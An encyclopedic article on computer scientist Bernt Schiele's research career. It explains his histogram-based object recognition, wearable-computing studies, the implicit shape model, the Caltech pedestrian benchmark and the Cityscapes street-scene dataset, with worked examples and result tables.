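# Bernt Schiele's career in computer vision

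## Education and doctoral research in Grenoble

Bernt Schiele (born 1968) is a German computer scientist who works on computer vision, the field that builds programs to extract information from images and video. Since 2010 he has been a director at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken and a professor at Saarland University. His doctoral work in the 1990s was on object recognition, the task of deciding which known object, or which kind of object, an image shows.

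### Studies in Karlsruhe, Grenoble and Pittsburgh

Schiele studied computer science at the University of Karlsruhe. He went to Grenoble to write his master's thesis in robotics, and in 1993 he earned a French research degree there, the *diplôme d'études approfondies* (DEA). He received his Karlsruhe diploma in 1994, according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' profile *Prof. Dr. Bernt Schiele*.

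As part of the robotics research in Grenoble, Schiele and James L. Crowley tested four ways for a mobile robot to estimate its position in *A comparison of position estimation techniques using occupancy grids* (1994). An occupancy grid is a map that divides the floor into cells and records how likely each cell is to be occupied. The robot fills it in from ultrasonic range readings. The existing techniques were unreliable and took a lot of computing. Crowley became Schiele's doctoral supervisor.

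Also in 1994, Schiele spent time with Alex Waibel's group at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Waibel was building computer interfaces that combine speech with gesture and other cues. A speech recogniser that listens all the time can't distinguish speech addressed to it from speech addressed to somebody else in the room. In *Gaze-Tracking based on Face-Color*, Schiele and Waibel (1995) used a camera to work out which way the person was facing. Their program found the largest moving skin-coloured object in view and counted how often each colour occurred in it. It used these counts to brighten the face against the background, then passed the resulting 32-by-32-pixel image to a small neural network.

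The network distinguished left, right and straight ahead 95.65% of the time on two people who did not appear in the training images. A finer version with 15 output directions was off by about 12 degrees on average. This evidence is weak because Schiele and Waibel made their 14,520 test images by shifting 120 photographs. Still, a table of how often each colour occurs is a histogram, and Schiele's doctorate turned out to be about histograms.

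Schiele earned his doctorate at the Institut National Polytechnique de Grenoble with a thesis on "Object Recognition using Multidimensional Receptive Field Histograms", and then moved to MIT. The *Curriculum Vitae Prof. Dr. Bernt Schiele* from the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, dates the doctorate from 1994 to 1997.

### What made recognition hard

One common approach to recognition at the time used geometry. A program would find corners and edges in an image and try to pair them with those of a stored model. Researchers call this the correspondence problem, and the computation it requires grows quickly. If an image contains 100 corner points, there are 970,200 ordered ways to match just three corners of the model to them. Other methods skipped the pairing but needed the object already cut out from its background, which is hard to do before you know what the object is.

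In 1991, Michael Swain and Dana Ballard had avoided both difficulties with a program that counted the pixels of each colour in an image region and compared the counts with those of stored objects. This requires no pairing, and the counts change only a little when the object turns slightly or something covers a corner of it. But they change a lot with the lighting, so a white cup under a yellow lamp has the colour counts of a yellow cup.

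In *Object Recognition Using Multidimensional Receptive Field Histograms*, Schiele and Crowley (1996) adapted the earlier method of counting colours to count measurements of local shape instead.

### How the method works

The measurements come from filters. A filter is a small grid of weights; the program lays it over a pixel and its neighbours, multiplies each brightness by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products. For a Gaussian derivative filter, the weights are the slope of a bell-shaped surface:

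G(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²),  ∂G/∂x = −(x / σ²) · G(x, y)

The weights are positive on one side and negative on the other, so the response is zero on an evenly lit patch and large where brightness changes from left to right. A second filter does the same for changes from top to bottom. The number σ sets the width of the bell and therefore the size of the detail that the filter picks up. (The name "receptive field" comes from the physiology of vision, where it means the patch of the visual field to which a nerve cell responds.)

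Two properties of these filters reduce the number of photographs needed. The response at any angle θ is cos θ times the first response plus sin θ times the second, so the program can compute how an object would look when tilted without a picture of it in that position. It can also simulate a change in size by changing σ. In one experiment, Schiele and Crowley computed five histograms from a single image of each object, with σ ranging from 0.8 to 1.2.

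To correct for changes in the strength of the light, they divided each response by the overall strength of the signal in the same small window. Doubling every brightness value doubles both numbers, so their ratio stays the same. This does not correct for changes in the light's direction, which the 1996 experiments did not include.

Each pixel now has two or more numbers. The program splits the range of each number into bins, say 32, and sets up a table with one cell for every combination of bins, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 cells for two filters. Every pixel adds one to its cell, and the finished table is the receptive field histogram. Because the table counts combinations, it records how often a strong left-to-right change occurs with a weak top-to-bottom one, which two separate tables would lose. It doesn't store positions, so sliding the object across the image makes no difference.

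Using fewer, coarser bins makes the histogram more stable when the viewpoint changes, but it also makes different objects harder to tell apart. Schiele and Crowley found that adding more filters could make them distinguishable again.

### Comparing histograms

Swain and Ballard had compared histograms by intersection, which means taking the smaller of the two values in each bin and adding these up. Suppose a test image has the histogram (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the database holds object A with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and object B with (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The score is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9 for A and 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6 for B, so the program picks A.

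That is the right answer, but B does rather well for an object with such a different histogram. Intersection works best when each object fills only a few cells, so that different objects hardly overlap, and receptive field histograms are usually not like that. The alternative was the chi-square measure from statistics, which is a distance, so smaller is better:

χ²(h, t) = Σ (h − t)² / (h + t)

In the same example, the distance is about 0.025 to A and 0.394 to B, so B is now more than fifteen times as far away as A.

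The difference also matters in practice. Schiele and Crowley photographed 31 objects at six sizes in two series, which gave 372 images. They put one series in the database and tested the program on the other, using two filters at a time and 32 bins per filter. The table gives the percentage of test images the program recognised correctly for four of the seven filter pairs.

| Filter pair | Chi-square | Squared differences | Intersection |
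|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient strength and direction | 98.9 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| Left-right and top-bottom derivatives | 97.8 | 90.9 | 62.9 |
| Laplacian (a second-derivative filter) and gradient strength | 94.6 | 82.8 | 26.9 |
| Gabor filters (short wave patterns), finest size | 86.0 | 64.0 | 43.5 |

A variant of chi-square that divides by the stored histogram alone reached 100% with the first pair. A second experiment used 10 objects at eight orientations and several sizes. With the two simple derivatives, chi-square was correct on 99.4% of the 160 test images and intersection on 66.9%.

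The Gabor filters' histograms had changed the least when Schiele and Crowley added random noise to images in a separate test. Somewhat surprisingly, the finest Gabor pair still came last at recognising objects, which shows that a filter can be very stable without being much use for telling objects apart.

The 100% score came from 186 test images, which showed the same 31 objects at the same six sizes as the stored images. Schiele and Crowley described the system as "only an initial experiment". The result shows that the histograms carry enough information to tell a few dozen objects apart, but it is little evidence of whether the system could recognize a cup on a crowded desk.

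### Recognition from a few pixels

The trouble with the crowded desk is that a histogram of the whole image counts everything in it, including the desk. Schiele and Crowley (1996), in *Probabilistic object recognition using multidimensional receptive field histograms*, got around this by putting the same table to a different use. Divide each cell by the total count, and the table for an object O gives the probability p(M | O) of getting the filter measurement M at a point on that object. Bayes' rule then turns this around. For measurements M₁ to M_K taken at K points of a new image, the probability that they come from object Oₙ is

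p(Oₙ | M₁, …, M_K) = p(Oₙ) · ∏ₖ p(Mₖ | Oₙ) / Σᵢ [ p(Oᵢ) · ∏ₖ p(Mₖ | Oᵢ) ]

Here p(Oₙ) is the prior probability of object Oₙ, the products run over the K measurements, and the sum runs over all objects in the database.

In the earlier example, suppose objects A and B are equally likely to begin with. If one pixel falls in the first bin, which has probability 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, the probability of A rises to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%. A second pixel in the same bin raises it to 96%. A third pixel in the middle bin leaves it unchanged, because that bin is equally common in both objects. A handful of well-chosen points can therefore be enough to identify the object without correspondence, that is, without matching each point to a part of the object.

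Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the measurements are independent given the object. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent because their filter windows overlap, so a program that treats them as independent will be overconfident. Empty cells are also a problem, because a single measurement with probability zero rules an object out, however well everything else fits.

The method extends easily to scenes with several objects. The program applies the formula to one small region of the image after another and calculates, for each region, the probability of every object in the database. Where the value for the cup is high, there is probably a cup. This is a step towards object detection, which means finding where objects of a given kind are in an image, although the program still looks for one particular cup rather than cups in general. Working region by region also helps the method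 cope with occlusion, because if a book hides half of the cup, the regions on the other half still give usable measurements.

By 2000 the two researchers had tested this on a much larger scale. Their program identified more than 100 objects, even with large parts of them hidden, and handled scenes with several objects at arbitrary positions and orientations. It ran in real time because it filtered the image only once and then needed just one table lookup per object for each measurement.

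### Known objects and new ones

In all of these experiments, the program had to recognise objects that it had already stored. Recognising an unfamiliar cup as a cup is a different task, and the thesis method had no good way to do it, because the histogram of one cup does not show which of its counts are typical of cups in general.

In 2004, Oskar Linde and Tony Lindeberg of KTH in Stockholm measured this gap in *Object Recognition Using Composed Receptive Field Histograms of Higher Dimensionality*. They tested several kinds of histogram on benchmark datasets, which are shared sets of labelled images used to compare methods. One of these datasets was ETH-80, with 80 objects in eight categories such as apples, cups and horses. They included a six-dimensional histogram that Schiele and Crowley had used by 2000, which combined gradient strength and the Laplacian at three scales. It put 0.94%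 of the images in the wrong category when the database held other views of the same object, and 24.2% when every view of the test object was removed. The second test also used views from above, but that can hardly account for a gap of this size.

The comparison step caused some of the errors. The figures above come from picking the single closest stored image. When Linde and Lindeberg instead used a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between categories from many examples, the error on unseen objects fell from 24.2% to 10.4%. With plain first derivatives, the other type of histogram from Grenoble, it fell from 19.9% to 6.9%. The old histograms therefore contained more information about categories than the original comparison method could extract.

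Linde and Lindeberg's main improvement was to combine more measurements in each histogram. On COIL-100, a set of 100 objects photographed every five degrees through a full turn, the six-dimensional histogram had an error rate of 12.62% with four stored views per object. A 14-dimensional histogram that restored colour information reduced this to 5.68%, or 2.87% with the support vector machine. Histograms this large would normally be impossible to store, since 16 dimensions with 15 bins each produce more than 10¹⁸ cells. But a 256-by-256-pixel image can fill at most 65,536 cells, so Linde and Lindeberg stored only the occupied ones in a sorted list.

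In a later, longer study, *Composed Complex-Cue Histograms*, Linde and Lindeberg (2012) correctly categorised 97.7% of unseen ETH-80 objects. Their best histogram reduced 25 derivative measurements to 20 and used only two bins for each. Another histogram was nearly as accurate, and most of its errors were confusions between cows, horses and dogs, which in this dataset are plastic toys painted with similar patterns. Colour helped most with recognising individual objects, while brightness patterns alone worked better for categories. However, the object images were taken under controlled lighting, and Linde and Lindeberg warned that raw colour and brightness values could fail when the light changes, the same weakness that had led Schiele and Crowley to look for an alternative.

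These later studies left the problem of background unsolved. Both computed one histogram per image, on pictures where the object fills most of the frame. In the 2004 tests on photographs with real backgrounds, many of the remaining errors seemed to come from matching the scenery. Other researchers were meanwhile using local histograms. David Lowe's SIFT, from 1999, counts gradient directions in small neighbourhoods around selected points and records roughly where in each neighbourhood they occur. In 2005 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs extended this kind of counting to larger regions to find people in images.

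## MIT, ETH Zurich and TU Darmstadt: recognising objects, people and activities

In 1997 Schiele joined Alex Pentland's group at the MIT Media Laboratory as a postdoctoral associate and visiting assistant professor. He was an assistant professor at ETH Zurich from 1999 to 2004 and then, until 2010, a full professor at TU Darmstadt, where he led the Multimodal Interactive Systems group. His MIT post ended in 1999 according to the CV in the Max Planck Society's *Prof. Bernt Schiele*, but in 2000 according to his own CV at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, which would mean it overlapped with the Zurich post.

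### A hat with two cameras

Pentland's group worked on wearable computing, which uses computers and sensors worn on the body and meant to recognise what the wearer is doing. In *Situation Aware Computing with Wearable Computers*, Schiele, Thad Starner and colleagues (1999) pointed out that most computers use sensors only to take direct input from the user. A camera on the user's head could instead follow the user's whole situation. Starner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on wearable computing under Pentland, brought the wearable equipment and the statistical models, and Schiele brought object recognition.

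Since 1995 the group had been giving tours of the laboratory with a head-mounted display that laid text and short films over the exhibits. The software identified each exhibit by a tag of coloured squares. In 1998 Schiele, Pentland and two colleagues built DyPERS, which recognised the objects themselves and so needed no tags.

Also in 1998, Starner, Schiele and Pentland tried a much harsher setting in *Visual Contextual Awareness in Wearable Computing*. Every weekend, MIT students played a game called Patrol, in which teams hunted each other through a campus building with rubber dart guns. For the study, a player wore a hat with two wide-angle cameras, one facing forward and one pointing down at the hands and body, and carried a video recorder in a backpack. The researchers wanted to know whether a program could tell from the video alone which of 14 areas the player was in. Some of these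 areas were mirror-image copies of the same classroom.

The program used only three small patches of each frame: the centre of the forward view, the floor just ahead of the player, and the player's nose. It took the average red, green, blue and brightness values of each patch. The nose always appears in the same place in the downward view, so a change in its colour suggests that the lighting has changed.

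Starner and colleagues used hidden Markov models, which Starner had already applied to sign language, to turn these 12 numbers per frame into a route. A hidden Markov model treats a process as a sequence of states that nobody observes directly. Each state has its own probabilities for the measurements it produces and for the state that comes next. The researchers gave each area of the building its own small model and used the training video to estimate the probabilities of moving between areas. The program then searched for the most probable path through the building.

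The training video lasted 24.5 minutes and contained 87 moves between areas. The test video lasted 19.3 minutes and contained 55. The score was

accuracy = (N − D − S − I) / N

where N is the number of areas in the test video, D the number of changes the program missed, S the number of areas it labelled wrongly, and I the number of changes it reported that never happened. With three states per area, the accuracy was 82%, which means 10 errors. Simply picking the area with the most similar average colours scored −485%, because the program kept flickering from one area to another and made more than 300 errors.

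The researchers also cut the test video at the boundaries by hand and gave the program one area at a time. Accuracy fell to 49% on this seemingly easier task, so much of the information was evidently in the order of the rooms. The 82% is probably a little optimistic, because Starner and colleagues used the test video itself to find that three states worked best. Four states gave 76% and five gave 40%.

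The team used Schiele's receptive field histograms to try to recognise what the player was doing. By then his program could identify 76% of the test images of 103 objects from less than 7% of the object's area. In Patrol it compared 16 regions of the picture with sample images of three classes of action, and a second set of hidden Markov models interpreted the resulting 48 probabilities. The system recognised all six sequences of aiming or shooting, probably because the player's arm is stretched out. It also got one of two reloading sequences right, and six of seven showing anything else. The test used only fifteen short sequences, all cut out by hand, so it shows little about how well the system would work on continuous video.

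### Interruptions and daily routines

One use Starner and colleagues had in mind was deciding when to hold back a phone call or e-mail. In Zurich, Schiele worked on this problem with Nicky Kern. In *Context–Aware Notification for Wearable Computing*, Kern and Schiele (2003) distinguished the wearer's personal interruptibility from social interruptibility, which concerns the people nearby. For example, a loud beep during a lecture would disturb the rest of the room, even though a bored wearer might welcome the message. Their model therefore used both values to decide whether and how to notify the wearer.

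Kern and Schiele argued that the computer can combine "tendencies" from several sensors, each making an interruption seem more or less acceptable, without first recognising the complete situation. According to *Direct Interruptablity Prediction and Scenario-based Evaluation* (2005), a study by another team, Kern and Schiele's set-up used accelerometers and a microphone. Labels entered on a hand-held computer recorded activities such as sitting or walking and surroundings such as a street or a restaurant, and fixed rules translated these into tendencies. The other team found the results promising enough to use the same kinds of sensor, but changed the labelling.

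Fixed rules require somebody to decide in advance which situations matter. Kern and Schiele's next version instead found recurring situations in unlabelled acceleration, sound and location data. *Towards Personalized Mobile Interruptibility Estimation* (Kern and Schiele, 2006) then turned to estimates for individual users. Researchers at Nokia still used the distinction between personal and social interruptibility more than a decade later, in *On-Wearable AI to Model Human Interruptibility* (2018).

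Routines such as commuting or office work are harder to recognise than walking because they consist of many short activities in no fixed order. In Darmstadt, Huynh, Fritz and Schiele applied topic models, a method from text analysis, to this problem in *Discovery of activity patterns using topic models* (2008). A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, and treats each document as a mixture of these groups. In their version, activities such as queuing or sitting at a desk replace the words, stretches of a day replace the documents, and the groups correspond to routines. The program can find these routines without anyone first defining what they consist of.

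At the time, researchers in this field designed by hand the measurements that a program extracted from sensor signals. The leading methods now use neural networks that learn directly from the data, as *Tutorial on Deep Learning for Human Activity Recognition* (Bock, Hölzemann and colleagues, 2021) describes.

### The implicit shape model

Schiele returned to two problems left unsolved in Grenoble: separating objects from their background and recognising unfamiliar objects of a known kind. He worked on them with Bastian Leibe and, later, Aleš Leonardis of the University of Ljubljana. *Robust Object Detection with Interleaved Categorization and Segmentation* (Leibe, Leonardis and Schiele, 2007) described their method, the implicit shape model, in full. The method detected objects and also marked which pixels belonged to each one.

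Leibe and colleagues' program first finds evidence for a car and then uses what it has learned about cars to work out the outline. They chose this order because a black car and the shadow under it may have no visible border between them.

Training starts with a codebook, a collection of typical local patches. In one experiment, the program took 6,413 patches of 25 by 25 pixels from 50 photographs of cars and grouped similar ones together. The researchers discarded the groups that contained just one patch, which were more than half of the total, and kept the other 863, each represented by its average. The program then went through the training photographs again and, wherever a patch resembled a codebook entry, stored the patch's position relative to the centre of the car. An entry showing a wheel, for example, might have positions to the lower left and lower right of the centre.

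In a new image, the program compares the patches it finds with the codebook. Each match produces votes for where the object's centre might be:

p(oₙ, x | f, ℓ) = Σᵢ p(x | oₙ, Cᵢ, ℓ) · p(oₙ | Cᵢ, ℓ) · p(Cᵢ | f)

Here f is the patch, ℓ its location, Cᵢ a codebook entry, oₙ the kind of object and x the position of its centre. From right to left, the factors are the probability that the patch is an instance of the entry, the probability that this entry indicates the object rather than background, and the probability that the centre is then at x. If a patch matches two entries equally well and one of them has four stored positions, each of those positions receives a vote of ½ × ¼ = ⅛, leaving aside the middle factor.

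Size is a third coordinate, alongside horizontal and vertical position. If a wheel is twice as large as it was in training, its votes land twice as far from the wheel and count towards a car twice the size.

Votes from the parts of a real car pile up near its centre, while votes from the background mostly scatter. The program counts the votes in coarse bins to find promising places, then refines each place with a mean-shift search, which repeatedly moves a small window to the weighted average of the votes inside it until the window stops moving. The window is larger for larger objects, because errors in the positions of the votes grow with object size.

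This arrangement ties each part to the centre but not to the other parts. The program can therefore combine a front leg from one training cow with a hind leg from another, and recognise a cow in a pose that does not appear in its training images. It therefore also needs fewer of those images.

The program finds the outline by tracing the votes at a peak back to the patches that produced them. Every stored position has a small mask, taken from a training image, that marks which pixels in the patch belonged to the object. For each pixel in the new image, the program averages the masks that cover it, giving more weight to those with stronger votes. A pedestrian in front of a car is left out of the car's outline because the pedestrian's patches did not vote for the car's centre.

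The last step chooses between overlapping detections. Two neighbouring cars can produce a false third peak between them. The usual remedy was to discard the weaker of two overlapping boxes, but this also discards real cars that stand partly behind others. Leibe and colleagues instead counted the pixels that a detection explained and a stronger one did not, and kept the detection only if this count outweighed a fixed penalty for adding another object. This follows the principle of minimum description length, under which the best explanation is the one that describes the data most briefly. Leonardis had worked out how to select hypotheses this way in 1995, and the voting and the outlines came from Leibe and Schiele's papers of 2003 and 2004.

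Leibe and colleagues tested the method on 170 images containing 200 cars seen from the side. They set the detection threshold so that the share of cars found equalled the share of detections that were correct. Voting alone found 91% of the cars, and the final step raised this to 97.5%, or 195 cars with five false alarms. An earlier method by Rob Fergus and colleagues had reached 88.5%. But Jim Mutch and David Lowe had already reported 99.9% in 2006, before the paper appeared.

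The results on cows are perhaps more impressive, since cows change shape as they walk. In 2,217 video frames, the program found 91.2% of the cows, and 98% of its detections were correct. It still found 69% of the cows when half of the animal was out of sight. People in crowds were harder to detect, and in 206 street photographs with 595 labelled pedestrians, the best version found 476 and made 119 false detections.

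Leibe and colleagues trained their car detector on 50 images, and said comparable systems usually used ten to a hundred times as many. However, someone had to trace the outline of the car in each image. Each detector also covered only one viewpoint. In a harder set of motorbike pictures, only 39% of the motorbikes appeared from the side, so a detector trained on side views could not be expected to find the rest.

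### Comparing pedestrian detectors

By this time many groups were building pedestrian detectors, mainly for use in cars, but they tested them on different images and counted errors in different ways. Schiele and his doctoral student Christian Wojek joined Piotr Dollár and Pietro Perona of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to compare the detectors consistently. *Pedestrian Detection: A Benchmark* (2009) tested seven detectors. A larger study, *Pedestrian Detection: An Evaluation of the State of the Art* (2012), covered sixteen and came out after Schiele had moved to Saarbrücken.

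Their benchmark dataset came from about ten hours of video filmed from a car in ordinary Los Angeles traffic. Annotators drew 350,000 boxes around some 2,300 pedestrians in 250,000 frames. They marked each person in a few frames, then corrected the boxes that software filled in between. The work took about 400 hours. For anyone partly out of sight, they drew one box around the visible part and another around the whole person, which made it possible to measure the effect of occlusion.

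Dollár and colleagues also calculated which pedestrians matter most to a driver. With their camera, a person 1.8 metres tall who appears h pixels high is about 1,800/h metres away. At 55 km/h, the car reaches someone 80 pixels high in 1.5 seconds, which may be too late for a warning. Someone 30 pixels high is four seconds away. In the video, 69% of pedestrians were between these two sizes, but most research had concentrated on people more than 100 pixels high.

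The researchers got nearly all the detectors, already trained, from the people who had built them. They counted a detection as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box was more than half of the total area the two covered. Any detector finds more people if it is allowed more false alarms, so a single miss rate means little. Dollár and colleagues therefore averaged the miss rate at nine settings, ranging from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. They called the result the log-average miss rate because the settings are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

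Schiele and his colleagues ran the detectors on whole images, whereas many earlier tests had used cropped windows that either contained a person or didn't. The two kinds of test ranked the detectors quite differently. In the cropped tests, two detectors had learned to exploit traces that cropping had left at the edges of the windows.

The table gives the log-average miss rate in percent for four of the sixteen detectors, so lower is better. VJ is Paul Viola and Michael Jones's 2004 design, and HOG is Dalal and Triggs's 2005 detector. ChnFtrs, by Dollár, Perona and others, combines colour and gradient measurements. MultiFtr+Motion, by Schiele and colleagues in Darmstadt, adds movement between frames.

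| Pedestrians tested | VJ | HOG | ChnFtrs | MultiFtr+Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80 pixels high, fully visible | 90 | 44 | 35 | 22 |
| 30 to 80 pixels high, fully visible | 99 | 87 | 77 | 80 |
| At least 50 pixels high, up to 35% hidden | 99 | 84 | 73 | 73 |
| Under 30 pixels high | 100 | 97 | 95 | 97 |
| More than 35% hidden | 99 | 96 | 95 | 93 |

Detectors had clearly improved since 2004, but only at finding people who were large in the image and fully visible. All sixteen failed almost completely on people who were far away or mostly hidden. Part-based detectors lost as much accuracy as the others when people were partly hidden, which was surprising because they look for pieces of the body separately.

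In the main comparison, the top three detectors were all the evaluators' own. That deserves some suspicion, but they published the test code and every detector's output, and the rankings were fairly similar on other groups' datasets. A detector by Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues came first on two of those datasets. The differences among the top six were not statistically significant. The comparison did not include the implicit shape model. Dollár and colleagues noted that methods of its type often fail at low resolution, where they find too few distinctive points on a person.

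These results came before deep learning. Within a few years, the leading detectors used convolutional neural networks, which learn features from labelled images instead of relying on hand-designed ones.

### Human pose

A box shows where a person is but not how their arms and legs are positioned. Mykhaylo Andriluka, Stefan Roth and Schiele, who had already worked together in Darmstadt on tracking people, addressed this in 2009 in *Pictorial Structures Revisited*. They trained a separate detector for each body part and connected the parts in a tree, with the torso at the root and learned probabilities for how each part lies relative to its neighbour. Because a tree has no loops, a program can combine the evidence for all the parts exactly without trying every possible arrangement of the limbs. The same approach worked for finding pedestrians and for estimating upper-body or full-body pose,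 tasks for which other researchers had built separate systems.

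## Director at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics

A Max Planck director heads a department at an institute of the Max Planck Society, Germany's main organisation for basic research, and decides what the department works on and whom it hires. The directors of an institute take turns serving as managing director, with responsibility for the whole institute.

### A fifth department

When Schiele arrived in 2010, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics had departments for algorithms, bioinformatics, computer graphics and databases. His department became the fifth that summer, according to the institute's *Bericht 2011* (2011). The group finished moving from Darmstadt on 1 October and brought the institute to its planned size, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *News Archiv*. Schiele also became a professor of computer science at Saarland University.

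By the time of the 2011 report, the department had twelve scientists, compared with about 40 in algorithms and in computer graphics. Schiele was already managing director of the whole institute, which had more than 190 researchers, about half of them from abroad.

The department's original German name translates as "Image Processing and Multimodal Sensor Processing". "Multimodal" means combining different kinds of data, such as video, sound and acceleration. The name covered the two subjects Schiele brought from Darmstadt, computer vision and activity recognition. Both subjects shared machine learning methods, which in 2011 were mostly probabilistic models. These models can represent the uncertainty in sensor readings.

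The department later became "Computer Vision and Multimodal Computing", and Saarland Informatics Campus now lists it as "Computer Vision and Machine Learning". The current name adds machine learning and no longer refers to sensors. A name is loose evidence about research, and Schiele had used probabilities learned from data since his thesis, but the recent titles in ML Anthology's *Schiele, Bernt* fit the change. Many are about neural networks themselves, including how to guarantee that their output is stable, display what they have learned, and build networks that people can understand.

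In the early years the department worked a lot on people and traffic. It tracked pedestrians from moving cameras and tried to reconstruct the three-dimensional scene around them, so that a car might one day predict where they would walk. It also continued the Darmstadt work on human pose. In 2014 Andriluka, Schiele and two colleagues published a benchmark dataset of about 25,000 images with the joints of about 40,000 people marked. The images came from online videos of several hundred everyday activities.

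### Cityscapes

The department's best-known benchmark dataset came from its work on traffic. Self-driving cars need very reliable vision, but researchers had few labelled street images, and each dataset covered only one city. CamVid had about 700 images from Cambridge, KITTI about 700 from Karlsruhe, and a Daimler dataset 500 from Heidelberg. Neural networks had improved quickly on other tasks once researchers had large datasets to train them on, but there was no such dataset for street scenes.

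*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler et al., 2016) had nine authors from the carmaker Daimler, TU Darmstadt, TU Dresden and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. Marius Cordts worked at both Daimler and TU Darmstadt. Schiele's co-authors included Mohamed Omran and Rodrigo Benenson from his own department, and Stefan Roth of TU Darmstadt, who also wrote with him on human pose.

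The main task in Cityscapes is semantic labelling, or assigning a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. The Caltech pedestrian benchmark had used boxes, which are not much use for describing a road or a pavement. The Cityscapes labels also distinguish individual people and vehicles.

#### Images and labels

The team drove through 50 cities, mostly in Germany, over several months in spring, summer and autumn. Two cameras behind the windscreen, 22 centimetres apart, recorded 17 frames a second. The difference between their views gives the distance to objects. The researchers picked 5,000 varied images from 27 of the cities for detailed labelling. From the other 23, they took an image every 20 seconds or 20 metres, whichever came first, until they had 20,000 for rougher labelling.

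For the detailed labels, annotators drew polygons around everything in the scene, starting with the most distant objects and working forwards. A car drawn on top of a building cuts off the part of the building behind it, so nobody has to trace the same border twice, and the order of the polygons shows which object is in front. Each image took more than an hour and a half, including checks, or at least 7,500 hours for the whole set.

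The rough labels took less than seven minutes per image, because annotators only had to keep each polygon to a single class and could leave the pixels near the edges blank. Labeling all 20,000 images this way therefore took less than a third of the time spent on the 5,000 detailed ones.

To check the quality, two annotators independently labelled the same 30 images in detail. They chose the same label for 96% of the pixels, or 98% without the pixels that at least one of them had marked as unclear. The rough labels matched the detailed ones on 97% of the pixels they covered. These figures are reassuring, but most pixels in a street scene belong to large surfaces such as roads and buildings, so annotators could disagree about many thin poles without changing the figures much.

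Cordts and colleagues defined 30 classes but used only 19 for scoring because the others were too rare. They divided the detailed images into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation (checking a program during development) and 1,525 for the final test, and kept the test labels secret. All the images from a city are in the same group, so a program can't do well by memorising streets that appear in the test.

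Each of the three groups has a similar mix of regions, city sizes and times of year. A network trained on the validation images scored 3.8 percentage points higher on test images from the end of the year than on the whole test set. Cordts and colleagues suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn weather was the reason. They found a gain of 4.5 points on images taken at low temperatures and a loss of 0.9 points on those taken in warm weather, which supports this explanation. They had avoided heavy rain and snow, so a high score on Cityscapes is not evidence that a program can handle either.

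#### Scoring

The main score, computed for each class, is intersection over union:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For cars, TP is the number of car pixels that the program labels correctly, FP is the number of other pixels that it labels as car, and FN is the number of car pixels that it misses. Suppose the cars in the test images cover 100 pixels, and the program labels 90 pixels as car, 80 of them correctly. Then TP is 80, FP is 10 and FN is 20, so the score is 80 / (80 + 10 + 20), or about 73%. The overall score is the average over the 19 classes, so trains count as much as roads.

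Within a class, however, large objects dominate the score. One pedestrian close to the camera can cover more pixels than a group further down the street, so a program could miss the group with little effect on its score. Cordts and colleagues therefore added a second score for people and vehicles. It weights each correct or missed pixel by the average object size in the class divided by the size of that pixel's object. A pedestrian a tenth of the average size then counts as much as an average one.

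The researchers tested both scores by reducing the resolution of the correct labels and treating the result as a program's answer. Halving the resolution hardly changed the ordinary score but clearly lowered the adjusted one, because it affected small objects most.

The best programs in 2016 scored about as well as the correct labels did in the same experiment when redrawn in blocks of 64 by 64 pixels. This was far better than a program that ignored the image and gave each position the class most common there in the training data, which scored about 10%. Copying the labels of the training image with the most similar layout scored 21%, even though the researchers used the correct answer to find that image.

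#### Results since 2016

Cordts released the first benchmark results on 1 March 2016. Researchers upload their program's labels to a server, which compares them with the secret labels and ranks the entries. Cityscapes' *Benchmark Suite* now lists four tasks: labelling pixels, separating individual objects, a combination of the two (added in 2019), and estimating the 3D position, size and orientation of vehicles (added in 2020).

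The table gives the IoU scores, in percent, from the Cityscapes results list for three early neural networks on the test images. Cordts himself trained FCN-8s, a standard network from 2015. Golnaz Ghiasi and Charless Fowlkes entered their network LRR-4x twice, with and without the rough labels. ResNet-38, by Zifeng Wu and colleagues, used both kinds of label.

| Class | FCN-8s | LRR-4x, detailed labels | LRR-4x, detailed and rough labels | ResNet-38 |
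|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 97.4 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| Car | 92.6 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 96.1 |
| Person | 77.1 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 86.8 |
| Pole | 47.4 | 58.6 | 59.4 | 67.6 |
| Bus | 48.6 | 56.8 | 67.7 | 87.6 |
| Truck | 35.3 | 43.6 | 51.2 | 75.2 |
| Average of all 19 classes | 65.3 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 80.6 |

Roads and cars were nearly solved from the start, so most of the progress came from rarer vehicles and thin objects. In the two LRR-4x entries, adding the rough labels raised the score for buses by almost 11 points and for trucks by almost 8, but barely changed the scores for people and poles. This makes sense, since the rough polygons supply many more examples of rare vehicles but little information about object boundaries.

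Researchers and companies still use Cityscapes to train and test programs for self-driving cars, driver assistance and robots. Ultralytics, a vision software company, reports scores of up to 83.6% for its YOLO26 models. This is not the record, and it isn't strictly comparable with the scores in the table because it comes from the validation images, whose labels are public. Still, it is only three points above the score of ResNet-38, a network from 2016, and the average score no longer separates good programs as clearly as it once did.

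### Joining images to language

Cityscapes represents each class only as one of 19 numbers, so a network trained on it learns nothing about what the word "truck" means. Schiele's department was also working on connecting images with language, which it was already studying in 2011.

Marcus Rohrbach wrote his doctorate on this with Schiele between 2010 and 2014. In 2013 they and computational linguists in Saarbrücken built a program that describes cooking videos in sentences. It first estimated what was happening in the video as a short list, such as the activity "cut", the tool "knife" and the object "carrot". It then used machine translation methods to turn the list into a sentence, as if the list were text in a foreign language. Rohrbach later worked at Meta and is now a professor at TU Darmstadt, where he runs the Multimodal Reliable AI laboratory, according to his homepage.

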